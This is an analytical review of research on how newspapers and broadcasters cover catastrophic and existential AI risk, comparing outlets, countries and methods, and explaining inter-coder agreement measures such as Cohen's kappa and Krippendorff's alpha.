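But the result is partly built into the method. Guo acknowledges that the program can't distinguish frightening wording from a frightening subject. A plain headline about a survey of scientists' views on extinction might count as fear-inducing because of its subject. Headlines about child sexual abuse material raise the same problem, since the subject is horrifying however carefully a journalist writes about it. The language model Llama 2 refused to classify these headlines, so the researchers themselves labelled them as fear-mongering.

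The period began in the month of the extinction statement, so it should also have favoured coverage of advanced AI. But the surge in negative headlines that Guo highlights came in the first week of July, more than a month after the statement, and Guo links it to worries about misinformation and ethics.

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) looked for fear in a much larger set of nearly 70,000 AI headlines. According to Such Science, which appears to be describing the same research, about 11% were fear-inducing and 39.7% were negative. The examples of frightening headlines include two about AI taking jobs, one about a "Godfather of A.I." warning of its dangers, and one that reads "AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses". A count of frightening headlines can therefore include articles about jobs and articles that criticise talk of extinction, so it doesn't measure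 catastrophe coverage.

### Four narratives about AI

Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three co-authors proposed another way to divide the news in a short article in the journal Nature Human Behaviour. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary by one co-author's university, reports that news about AI surged in 2023 and that 46% of the articles about generative AI were negative. It also describes four narratives:

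- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control and might cause human extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** AI should develop quickly because its benefits outweigh its risks, which are minimal.
- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculative dangers.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

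The researchers don't seem to have counted how much news follows each narrative. Anthis and colleagues and the university both describe the article as an analysis of the volume and sentiment of AI news that also proposed four narratives. The 46% figure measures tone, not how many of the negative articles were about extinction.

If someone did sort articles into the four narratives, the results would differ from those of Allaham and colleagues. Suppose that ten articles mention extinction. Four discuss nothing else, four also cover present harms and call for laws against both, and two quote investors who dismiss the fear. Allaham and colleagues would probably count at least the first eight as mentioning existential risk. Sorting by narrative would count only four as existential, four as balanced and two as accelerationist, so existential risk would look half as common in the same articles.

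### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction coverage often argue that it diverts attention from the harms AI already causes. The argument is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who worried that misguided fears about AI could divert resources in unproductive directions. In June 2023, the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". (The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial in order to respond to it.)

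Nielsen cites criticism of journalists by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who includes inequality and AI's use of energy and water among the neglected subjects. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff are more concerned that stories about a takeover by superintelligent machines distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power that is already happening.

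Some critics also think talk of extinction benefits AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports their argument that it makes a company's products sound powerful, which helps with publicity and investment. They also argue that it gives executives more influence over regulation and turns the discussion away from copyright and surveillance. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the news covered copyright less, because a company can benefit from stories about extinction without there being fewer stories about other issues.

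Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* offers one explanation of how attention to extinction could displace attention to other AI harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. In a newsroom, a reporter who spends a week on an open letter about extinction might have no time to investigate biased hiring software.

Newspapers don't reserve a fixed amount of space for AI dangers, which weakens the assumption that these dangers compete mainly with one another for coverage. AI news grew several times over after ChatGPT's launch, so an extra article about extinction may have replaced one about sport or property prices. It may even have led to more coverage of bias, if an editor concluded from it that readers were interested in AI's dangers.

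Content analysis can test the simplest form of the charge, that the number of stories about present harms fell. A drop in their share of coverage isn't enough to show this, because the number can rise at the same time.

The best available evidence suggests that coverage of both concrete dangers and existential risk from AI grew after ChatGPT's launch. We can estimate totals for the six months before and after the launch by multiplying the number of danger frames in each period by the proportion of each kind that annotators found in Ryazanov and colleagues' study. Sentences that present AI as a concrete danger, such as crime, cheating, lost jobs or a specific reported case, rose at least 17-fold, from at most 90 to about 1,600. Sentences about existential risk rose about 15-fold, from about 100 to about 1,400. The number of AI articles increased about sixfold over the same period.

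The samples are too small to say which grew faster, and the annotators had no separate category for bias. But if coverage of extinction had been replacing coverage of concrete harms, one would expect the opposite of these numbers. The pattern is similar in the Swedish opinion pieces, where the number of articles about short-term risks grew faster in 2023 than the number about long-term risks.

Coverage of present harms might still have grown faster if journalists had not been writing about extinction. Researchers could test this by checking whether articles about bias or surveillance fell below their previous trend in the days after an unexpected warning, especially in the newspapers that gave the warning the most space. None of these studies does this.

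Extinction could also get more space than other risks within the same article. In Allaham and colleagues' data, an article with ten paragraphs on extinction and one sentence on bias would count once for each risk. Counting the paragraphs on each risk would show whether this imbalance is common.

The critics may also be referring to readers' attention, which article counts can't measure. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe without consistently reducing their concern about immediate harms.

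The critics have a stronger case that the press neglected some subjects. In the statements that Allaham and colleagues coded by hand, existential risk came up 38 times, concentration of power 22 times and environmental harm 18 times. Whittaker and Zuboff can fairly say that the press wrote less about AI and power than about extinction, although the gap is small enough that part of it may be due to chance. These counts don't show that coverage of extinction caused the neglect. Economic harms and deception came up 240 times in the same sample, so if subjects compete for space, those two took far more of it than extinction did.

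## Which kinds of outlet give catastrophic risk the most space?

No kind of outlet clearly gives catastrophic risk the most space. In one international study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones when they wrote about AI's harms, but the most detailed American data on right-wing outlets come almost entirely from five websites. In Britain, the right-wing Daily Mail and the left-leaning Independent and Guardian published nearly the same number of articles mentioning existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. A Spanish team reported that headlines in regional newspapers became more anxious after the launch, but its measure has more to do with wording than with catastrophic risk. There are hardly any figures for broadcasters or the trade press.

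### Left and right in the United States

In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk came up in 9.1% of right-biased outlets' articles about AI harms and 6.8% of left-biased outlets'. The same team looked more closely at American politics in their six-country study, which covers 12,385 articles that report a harm or risk from AI. Of these, 7,983 came from 69 American websites. (The text says 7,893, but the totals in the tables only add up with 7,983.)

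They grouped the sites by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings:

| Group | Articles (approximate) | Three largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 980 | Mashable, Slate, Vox |
| Left-centre | 4,260 | Business Insider, The Washington Post, CNBC |
| Least biased | 460 | Benzinga, Channel NewsAsia, UPI |
| Right-centre | 1,800 | Forbes, Fortune, Fox Business |
| Right | 460 | Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller |

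Right-biased outlets wrote more than left-biased ones about misuse and discrimination. They wrote less about socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include job losses, inequality and energy use. An article can count in more than one row:

| Risk category | Right-biased | Left-biased |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 36.1% | 24.9% |
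| Socioeconomic and environmental | 25.7% | 36.7% |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Left-biased and right-biased outlets often reported opposite worries within the same category. In right-biased outlets, misuse included government attempts to "make AI woke", and discrimination included chatbots that favoured the left. Left-biased outlets wrote about far-right propaganda, mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

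The category closest to catastrophic risk is "AI system safety, failures & limitations". Allaham and colleagues report that, in this category, left-biased outlets focused on the weaknesses of existing systems, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-biased outlets focused on AI that could cause mass harm, wipe out humanity or take civilisation out of human control.

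That contrast rests on quoted examples, not on a count of extinction articles in each group. The researchers found that the share of the whole category varied between the five groups by more than chance would explain. But the category also includes unreliable programs, so this test can't show which group wrote most about extinction. GPT-4o sorted the risks, and its instructions defined AI pursuing its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities as separate subcategories. The researchers could probably get the missing count by having the model record which subcategory it chose.

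Some stories about catastrophe also appear in other categories. For example, the researchers' misuse category includes a very small number of articles from left-biased outlets about AI giving terrorists advice on biological weapons.

GPT-4o may also have counted articles that mocked warnings about extinction, because its task was to summarise every negative effect an article reported. This matters for the right-biased group, whose second-largest source is NewsBusters. A September 2026 NewsBusters article criticised ABC and NBC for their coverage of extinction fears. It falls outside the study period, which ended in 2024, but the data could include similar articles.

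### Five websites

Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller, RedState and The Patriot Post supplied 430 of the roughly 460 right-biased articles. Fox News's main website isn't among the five largest sources in either right-leaning group, so it contributed at most 58 articles. The results are therefore weak evidence about the right-wing news that most Americans see.

A single site, NewsBusters, could account for the whole difference in coverage of discrimination. It supplied 116 of the right-biased articles, and its focus on liberal bias gives it an obvious interest in politically biased chatbots. About 167 right-biased articles covered discrimination. In the extreme case where all 116 NewsBusters articles were among them, the share for the other right-biased sites would be only about 15%, well below the left's 24.9%.

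Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied 93% of the right-centre group's articles, so the group is in effect a sample of the business press. Its share for socioeconomic and environmental harms, 40.2%, is the highest of the five groups, as one might expect from publications that write about companies and jobs. The widest gap in that category is between right-centre and right-biased outlets, and it probably reflects the difference between business reporting and political commentary more than any difference in ideology.

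Even the least biased group has an odd mix of sources. More than half of its articles came from Benzinga, a stock market news site, and more than a quarter from Channel NewsAsia, based in Singapore.

The team's two studies also appear to conflict. In the six-country study, right-biased American outlets gave the least space to socioeconomic harms. In the 27-country study, right-biased outlets in North America gave the most space to "societal" risks, at 58.8%. This is probably because the societal category includes fraud and election misinformation as well as job losses, while the six-country study mostly counts deliberate deception as misuse, a category to which right-biased outlets also gave the most space.

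British evidence is mixed on whether an outlet's politics affects how it covers AI. A 2018 study by Brennen and colleagues, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics. Roe and Perkins, however, saw no political divide in how headlines from 2023 treated AI's dangers.

### Are regional newspapers more anxious?

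*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) compared one national and one regional newspaper from each of the United States, the UK, Spain, France and Germany. The study collected 1,682 headlines about AI from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it, and scored each for "AI anxiety", the feeling that AI is alien, opaque and independent of the people who make it.

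The score takes several steps to calculate:

1. The researchers measured features of each headline, such as whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it did something that people do, and whether the headline referred to the future or to uncertainty. They also measured features of clickbait, such as pronouns and easy wording, and counted the people, places and organisations named. Fewer names meant more anxiety.
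2. GPT-4o answered four questions about each headline. Did it present AI as able to dehumanise people, escape human control, make people obsolete, or do harm in the wrong hands?
3. The researchers dropped five features that fitted poorly with the rest. They standardised the remaining nine, so that each had an average of zero and the same spread.
4. Principal component analysis, a method that combines features that tend to vary together, turned the nine features into three weighted sums. The researchers added these up and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

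Before the rescaling, a headline's score is Σw₁ⱼzⱼ + Σw₂ⱼzⱼ + Σw₃ⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is the headline's standardised value on feature *j* and the three sets of weights *w* come from the analysis.

The average score rose by 10.6% after the launch. It rose by 61% in the regional newspapers but fell by 7% in the national ones, of which only El País showed an increase. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers with long experience of covering AI stayed calmer, while those that suddenly began covering it were less prepared. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional newspaper, had the lowest score of the ten newspapers. It had covered AI heavily before the launch, and many of its articles were about local people and projects.

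The index is a very indirect measure of catastrophe coverage. The headline "Will ChatGPT write your next love letter?" could easily score higher than "Scientists discuss human extinction in Geneva" (both are invented), even though only the second is about catastrophic risk. The first is a question, refers to the future, uses a pronoun and has ChatGPT doing something people do.

The timing also suggests that the index doesn't closely track extinction coverage. Scores in both groups of newspapers began to fall in March 2023, the month of the pause letter and the start of the busiest spring for warnings about AI. If the index closely tracked extinction coverage, scores would probably have risen.

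The question about AI escaping human control is much closer to catastrophic risk. Sanguinetti and Palomo have published their dataset, so other researchers could examine that question separately for national and regional newspapers.

### Does the 61% rise hold up?

The percentage rise in regional newspapers looks large partly because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a newspaper's average goes from 2 to 3, a rise of 50%. If zero were two points lower, the same change would be from 4 to 5, a rise of 25%. A newspaper that starts near the bottom of the scale, as La Voz de Galicia did, can therefore show a large percentage increase after a small change.

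There were also very few regional headlines from before the launch. The reported growth rates imply these numbers:

| Regional newspaper | Headlines before | Headlines after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Voz de Galicia | 79 | 156 | +59% |
| San Francisco Chronicle | 10 | 107 | +50% |
| Münchner Merkur | 5 | 188 | +19% |
| Manchester Evening News | 1 | 27 | +16% |

The fifth newspaper, Ouest-France, had only a handful. The increase at the Manchester Evening News therefore compares 27 headlines with a single one.

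The group's average score rose 61%, more than the score of any of these four newspapers. If the mix of newspapers had stayed the same, the average could not have risen faster than the score of the fastest-rising newspaper. So unless scores at Ouest-France jumped, some of the 61% must come from a change in the mix. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest newspaper, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards. Its smaller share would have raised the average even if no newspaper had changed how it wrote.

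Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge that the imbalance between newspapers may have distorted their results. Their nine features were also only weakly consistent with one another, scoring 0.587 on McDonald's omega, a standard measure of consistency for which researchers usually want at least 0.7. Named people and places, for instance, tended to vary in the opposite direction from what Sanguinetti and Palomo expected.

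Differences between countries are hard to interpret too. The three highest-scoring newspapers, the Manchester Evening News, The Guardian and The New York Times, all publish in English. The researchers machine-translated headlines from other languages into English, so part of the gap may come from translation. National styles of headline writing may also contribute.

One peer reviewer also asked why headlines alone were enough, and another asked whether anyone had checked GPT-4o's answers by hand. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that they had compared the results with several sentiment tools and coded headlines by hand where the methods disagreed. This would catch many mistakes, but not those where every method gave the same wrong answer.

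The study also found, independently of the index, that negative headlines became more common after ChatGPT's launch and positive ones less common. Positive headlines still clearly outnumbered negative ones.

### British broadsheets and tabloids

The closest thing to a count of catastrophe stories by newspaper is in a London School of Economics master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched the LexisNexis database for British newspaper articles published between ChatGPT's launch and 30 May 2023 that mentioned AI together with words like "extinction", "doomsday" or "existential threat". The search returned 423 articles, and removing the irrelevant ones left 196 from 33 newspapers.

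| Quality newspapers | Articles | Tabloids | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | 31 | Daily Mail | 32 |
| The Guardian | 30 | The Sun | 9 |
| The Times | 19 | Daily Star | 5 |
| The Telegraph | 14 | Metro | 1 |
| Financial Times | 12 | Daily Mirror | 1 |
| i | 6 | Daily Express | 1 |

The counts include Sunday editions and websites. The six quality newspapers in the table published 112 of the articles and the six tabloids published 49, including 32 in the Daily Mail. Most of the rest came from regional and local newspapers, which usually published one or two each.

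The dissertation doesn't give the total number of AI articles in each newspaper, so readers can't tell from its counts whether broadsheets devote a larger share of their AI coverage to extinction than tabloids do. Counting all the AI articles in the same newspapers over the same six months would provide the missing totals.

Horváthová also charted her search results by week, which gives a rough picture of how such coverage developed in the spring of 2023. It increased over the six months and peaked in May. More than half of the results were irrelevant, and the search stopped on the day of the extinction statement, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

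Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, and relatively few made it their main subject, so the number of articles doesn't show how much space a newspaper gives it. Article counts also ignore length. A 2,040-word Daily Mail piece headlined with the question of whether AI could destroy humanity counts the same as the Independent's 439-word report on the extinction statement.

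Horváthová analysed five articles closely, looking at their wording, whom they quoted and the wider interests involved. The Daily Mail piece used words like "sinister" and "monstrous" and suggested abandoning AI development. The Independent mainly relayed what the statement's signatories had said. In a Guardian essay, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of extinction silly and a distraction. In The Times, two Oxford professors warned against both an AI arms race and over-regulation. A columnist for Scotland's Herald briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before moving on to disinformation and the Scottish economy.

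The Daily Mail article expressed the most alarm of the five, which fits the usual idea of a tabloid. But Horváthová chose the articles to cover a range of views, so one article per newspaper is weak evidence of that newspaper's usual coverage. The Guardian's 30 articles also include its essay, even though the essay dismisses the danger.

Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing and says she opposes the focus on distant, abstract outcomes of AI. This probably affected her reading of the five articles more than it affected the counts. But her definition of existential risk did affect the counts, because it includes autonomous weapons and the "singularity" as well as extinction. Some of the 196 articles may therefore be about military drones.

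Larisa Kochetova has also compared how English-language tabloids and broadsheets write about AI, using computer searches of large text collections to study their themes, imagery and values. Such a comparison can show whether tabloids describe AI in more frightening terms, but only a count of articles would show whether they write about catastrophe more often.

### Television, radio and the business press

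British broadcasters may focus more on existential risk than newspapers do. Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* describes research by Mission Control into AI coverage on British radio and television. According to the research, national TV and radio set the agenda by presenting AI as an existential risk or a flashpoint. Talk stations such as LBC then turn the headlines into phone-ins about everyday concerns, and regional radio mostly follows, covering AI when there is a local story about scams or jobs.

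This is weak evidence. Mission Control's report also offers communications advice and argues that broadcasters need more positive case studies about AI, so the organisation has a reason to stress how gloomy existing coverage is. The pattern is still plausible, but it differs from Sanguinetti and Palomo's finding that anxiety grew fastest in the regional press. Regional radio and regional newspapers may cover AI differently, or the two studies may be measuring different things under similar names.

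Business newspapers seem to be more favourable to AI than general ones. Vergeer found this in a Dutch study cited by Allaham and colleagues, and Vicsek and colleagues found The Wall Street Journal more positive than The New York Times or The Washington Post. But a favourable newspaper can still report warnings of extinction. The Financial Times had 12 articles in Horváthová's collection, more than The Sun.

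None of these comparisons includes trade publications for professions such as medicine, law and engineering. These publications probably write mostly about the tools their readers use, and so rarely mention extinction, but this is a guess. Technology magazines are slightly better represented. Wired supplied 435 articles to the American data in the six-country study, but the researchers put it in the left-centre group with The New York Times, so its results can't be separated from the group average.

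A country's economic interests may matter as much as the type of outlet. For the master's thesis *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles about generative AI from four Taiwanese news outlets: ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and the Economic Daily News. Kung compared the outlets' topics, emotional language, sources and framing. The coverage was optimistic and patriotic overall, and journalists often linked AI to Taiwan's semiconductor industry and its place in the global supply chain. If even general news outlets write about AI as a national success story, comparing them with a business newspaper may reveal less than comparing them with outlets in a country that makes no chips.

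### Shared articles, paywalls and ratings

Newspapers don't write all of their own articles, which complicates comparisons between outlets. Nerlich noted in a University of Nottingham post, for example, that many newspapers carried the same warning from Rishi Sunak's adviser in June 2023. News agencies add to the overlap by supplying the same text to dozens of outlets. A regional newspaper that prints an agency report about extinction has given the subject space, but this is weak evidence of its own journalists' interests.

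Removing duplicates can also distort the counts for each outlet. Horváthová had LexisNexis group similar articles, and when duplicates still appeared, she kept the most recent one. If three newspapers ran the same report, only the last to publish it could end up being counted. This may help explain why the Daily Mirror and the Daily Express have only one article each in six months. Both belong to the publisher Reach, which also owns many of the regional titles on the list and often shares articles among them. A better comparison of outlets would count a shared article once for every newspaper that ran it, then repeat the count with only the newspapers' own reporting.

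Paywalls affect which outlets get into the data. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of 178,172 articles (17.5%) because the others were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The Wall Street Journal is not among the five largest sources in any of the political groups, although Shen found that it published a great deal about AI and risk. The sample may also misrepresent newspapers that charge for only some of their articles. Horváthová's database includes subscription newspapers such as The Times and the Financial Times, so the two studies differ in which outlets they include as well as in what they count.

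Political ratings are another rough tool. Media Bias/Fact Check rates a whole website, so a conservative's column in The Washington Post counts as left-centre coverage. Horváthová took her newspapers' political leanings from Wikipedia and reduced them to left and right. Both methods are reasonable for a first look, but opinion pieces are a likely place for arguments about extinction, and their writers may not share the newspaper's politics. Rating each author or article would be more accurate but much slower.

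A country's figures can also come mostly from one or two outlets. In the six-country study, the "AI system safety" category appears in 21.4% of Israeli articles about AI risks, 20.1% of American ones and 14.8% of Indian ones. But The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and The Times of India and NDTV together supplied 76% of the Indian ones. South Africa's figures depend just as heavily on the Daily Maverick. Choosing two or three different outlets could change the order of the countries.

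The most extreme case is in the 27-country study, where the left-biased group for the Middle East consists of one article, so any percentage for that group has to be 0% or 100%.

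## How do human coders classify articles, and how far do they agree?

Human coders usually agree on broad questions, such as whether a sentence presents AI as dangerous. It is unclear how well they agree when coding for catastrophe, because none of the studies described here gives a separate agreement score for it. A high overall score can hide disagreement about a rare category, since two people can give the same code to nearly every article and still disagree about most of the articles that either of them put in that category.

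### What a codebook has to settle

A codebook first defines the unit, the piece of text that receives a code. Roe and Perkins coded headlines, Ryazanov and colleagues coded sentences, and Bruinsma and colleagues coded whole articles. Short units are quicker to judge, but they leave out context. A coder who sees only the headline "Is this the end for us?" can't tell whether the article is about human extinction or job losses among travel agents.

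Researchers can set a codebook's categories in advance or draw them from the texts. Allaham and colleagues did both in their 27-country study. Harms that didn't fit the preset list went under "other", and the researchers then sorted these into new categories, including existential risk, until no more emerged.

Coders must also choose whether to record only an article's dominant frame or every frame in it. Vicsek and colleagues recorded enough detail to compare the two methods. When each article was counted by its dominant frame, benefits led costs by nine percentage points. But 27% of the articles stressed benefits while mentioning some costs, and 22% stressed costs while mentioning some benefits. Only 18% mentioned benefits alone and 15% costs alone, so counting every mention would shrink the gap to about three points. Counting only dominant frames would also leave out most articles that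 mention catastrophe in just a sentence or two.

Good codebooks also include rules for awkward cases. Vicsek and colleagues told coders to treat a possible cost the same as a certain one, unless the article itself called it unlikely. Many articles mention extinction only to say that it is improbable, so this exception can considerably change how many articles are counted as presenting extinction as a cost.

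Coders then need practice. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, three student coders worked through a range of examples with one of the researchers. The students also double coded some articles, meaning that more than one student coded the same article, so that the researchers could calculate how far they agreed.

### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose two coders answer yes or no for each of *N* articles.

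**Percent agreement** is the share of articles to which they give the same answer:

pₒ = (both yes + both no) ÷ N

It is easy to understand, but it gives coders credit for agreement that they could have reached by guessing.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one coder says yes to a share *a* of the articles and the other to a share *b*, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa more intuitive in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.69 means that the coders disagreed 31% as often as they would by chance.

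**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders as α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no question, this becomes α = 1 − (2N − 1)d ÷ (y × n), where *N* is the number of articles, *d* is the number they disagree about, and *y* and *n* are the total numbers of yes and no answers from both coders. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of Meg and Owen, who judge ten items and agree on six. They give 6 yes answers and 14 no answers between them, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) ÷ (6 × 14), or about 0.10, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

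Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure of agreement between coders because it works with any number of coders, ordered scales and missing data. Alpha is calculated separately for each variable, so a codebook with 40 questions needs 40 alphas.

Content analysts usually want an alpha of at least 0.80 and treat results between 0.667 and 0.80 as tentative. For kappa, researchers often use verbal labels, but two popular sets of labels give quite different impressions of the same score:

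| Kappa (approximate bands) | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Strong, or almost perfect above 0.90 |

*Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses Landis and Koch's labels but concedes that they are arbitrary. McHugh's labels are stricter because, as *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* explains, McHugh was thinking of clinical laboratories, where a high error rate can do serious harm. Miscoding a newspaper article is less dangerous, but the lower stakes don't make coding with a weak agreement score any more accurate.

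### Why 94% agreement can be poor

Suppose two coders read the same 200 AI articles. Each marks 10 as catastrophic, but they choose only 4 of the same ones:

| | B: catastrophic | B: not catastrophic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophic** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **A: not catastrophic** | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 188 of the 200 articles, or 94%. By chance, they would agree on 90.5% (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Alpha is also 0.37.

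The 94% agreement comes almost entirely from articles that are clearly not about catastrophe, such as reports on chip sales. A coder who marked every article as not catastrophic would agree with coder A on 95% of them, but would have a kappa of zero.

The same 94% agreement would be impressive for a common category. If each coder had marked 100 of the 200 articles and they had disagreed on 12, kappa would be 0.88.

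For rare categories, Vanbelle and colleagues describe a more direct measure, the proportion of positive agreement. It divides the number of articles that both coders marked by the average number that each marked, so here it is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. (The formula is the same as F1, with one coder in place of the program.)

Positive agreement is worth reporting next to kappa because it shows at once that the coders share fewer than half of their catastrophe articles.

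The amount of catastrophe coverage a researcher reports depends on how the researcher settles the coders' disagreements, even though both coders found 10 articles. Counting only the articles that both coders marked gives 4, or 2% of the collection, while counting those that either marked gives 16, or 8%. Any claim about what catastrophe articles are like, such as whom they quote, would also depend on which set the researcher used.

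The kappa of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.65, so the coders' agreement might be barely better than chance or reasonably good. Vanbelle and colleagues complain that medical researchers seldom report such intervals, and the news studies described here don't report them either.

### Is kappa too harsh on rare categories?

Some statisticians think that a low kappa despite high agreement reflects a fault in the formula. *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* reports an extreme case in which experts who checked health websites agreed 79.63% of the time on one criterion. Kappa was −0.113, which suggests that they agreed less often than they would by chance. Nearly all of the answers were the same, and the researchers concluded that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion.

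*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute over kappa. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all of the coders' answers, as if they had classified every item at random. Kraemer and co-authors reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the items are nearly all alike. On their view, a low kappa reflects a real difficulty in picking out the few items that differ.

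For catastrophe coverage, Kraemer's side has the better case. One alternative to kappa assumes that guessing coders toss a fair coin. It gives the two coders in the example a score of 0.88, but it gives 0.90 to the coder who marked nothing. Coders can therefore score higher by ignoring the category, which makes the measure useless for studying it.

A larger test would help. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a manual for text-coding software, advises double-coding enough material to expect at least five chance agreements on each code. If two coders each mark 5% of articles at random, they can expect to both mark 0.25% of them, so five chance agreements would require 2,000 articles, ten times as many as in the example. Few teams have the time for two people to read that much.

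### The Swedish opinion pieces

Bruinsma and colleagues expected risk to become a larger part of the Swedish debate about AI, and expected academics and industry to lead that debate rather than politicians. To test this, they searched the Mediearkivet news database for opinion and debate articles that mentioned AI. Of the 318 articles they found, they kept the 74 that were actually about AI.

Three of the researchers, one each from economics, computer science and political science, coded the articles. The team removed the writers' names and affiliations from the texts before coding began. For each article, a coder wrote a one-sentence summary, gave it a label of one or two words, chose a risk category, and explained the choice.

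Coders used three risk categories. Short-term risk meant a concrete, current problem, such as racial bias in police facial recognition systems. Long-term risk meant a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. Coders labelled everything else "no risk", including an article that urged Sweden to invest in the data-driven economy so that it wouldn't fall behind other countries.

The coders found 11 articles about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 with no risk in their core argument:

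| Writers | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

(The paper's stated totals for four of these five groups differ from the sums of their rows by one or two articles. The total for politicians is 14, for example, though the row adds up to 12.)

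Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, while politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. If all the groups were equally likely to write about long-term risk, the chance of this happening would be roughly 2%, based on the numbers in the table, or about 5% if the four pieces by one mathematician count as one. So the difference between the groups is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

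The researchers also sorted the academic writers by discipline. Computer scientists appear 15 times, 13 times under short-term risk, twice under no risk and never under long-term risk. The academics who wrote about long-term risk came from mathematics, economics, philosophy, neuroscience, data science and physics.

A Swedish computer scientist may still have written a long-term piece, because the breakdown covers only academics. One of the 11 pieces came from industry, where most of the writers worked in data or computer science.

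Giving each article only one topic isn't enough to find all the articles about catastrophe. The coders put six of the eleven articles about long-term risk in a group called "risk", which had nine articles in total. The other five were in other groups, so a researcher who looked only at the "risk" group would have missed nearly half of the articles about long-term risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues divided the texts among the three coders and reported no agreement score, which is the study's biggest weakness. If only one coder read each article, the other two couldn't correct that coder's mistakes, so it's unclear why using three should increase validity, as the researchers argue. It could even make the results less consistent if the coders drew the line between concrete and hypothetical risks in different places. The researchers admit that strict definitions were difficult because opinion writers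 are rarely specific about when a danger might arise.

One of the coders, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including the one that called talk of AI dangers scaremongering. The team reasonably had someone else code those two, but Johansson could still have coded articles by people on the other side of the debate. In a small country, a coder might also recognise a well-known writer's arguments even without the name.

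The counts may be right, but only 11 articles were coded as long-term, so reclassifying three of them would change that count by more than a quarter. Most of the 74 pieces fit on a single page, so all three coders could have read every piece in a few days and calculated alpha, a measure of their agreement.

### Why the published scores can't be ranked

Other teams did report agreement, and their scores look very different:

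| Study | What the coders judged | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues, danger | 400 sentences | 3 | 78.5% before ChatGPT's launch, 81.5% after (kappa 0.675 and 0.637) |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, human-like language | 390 sentences | 4 | 65% before, 59.5% after (kappa 0.545 and 0.425) |
| Allaham and colleagues | 1,060 summaries of harms | 31 | Alpha 0.97 |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Some of their 208 articles | Varied across 40 variables | Alpha generally above 0.80 |
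| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 articles | 3 | None reported |

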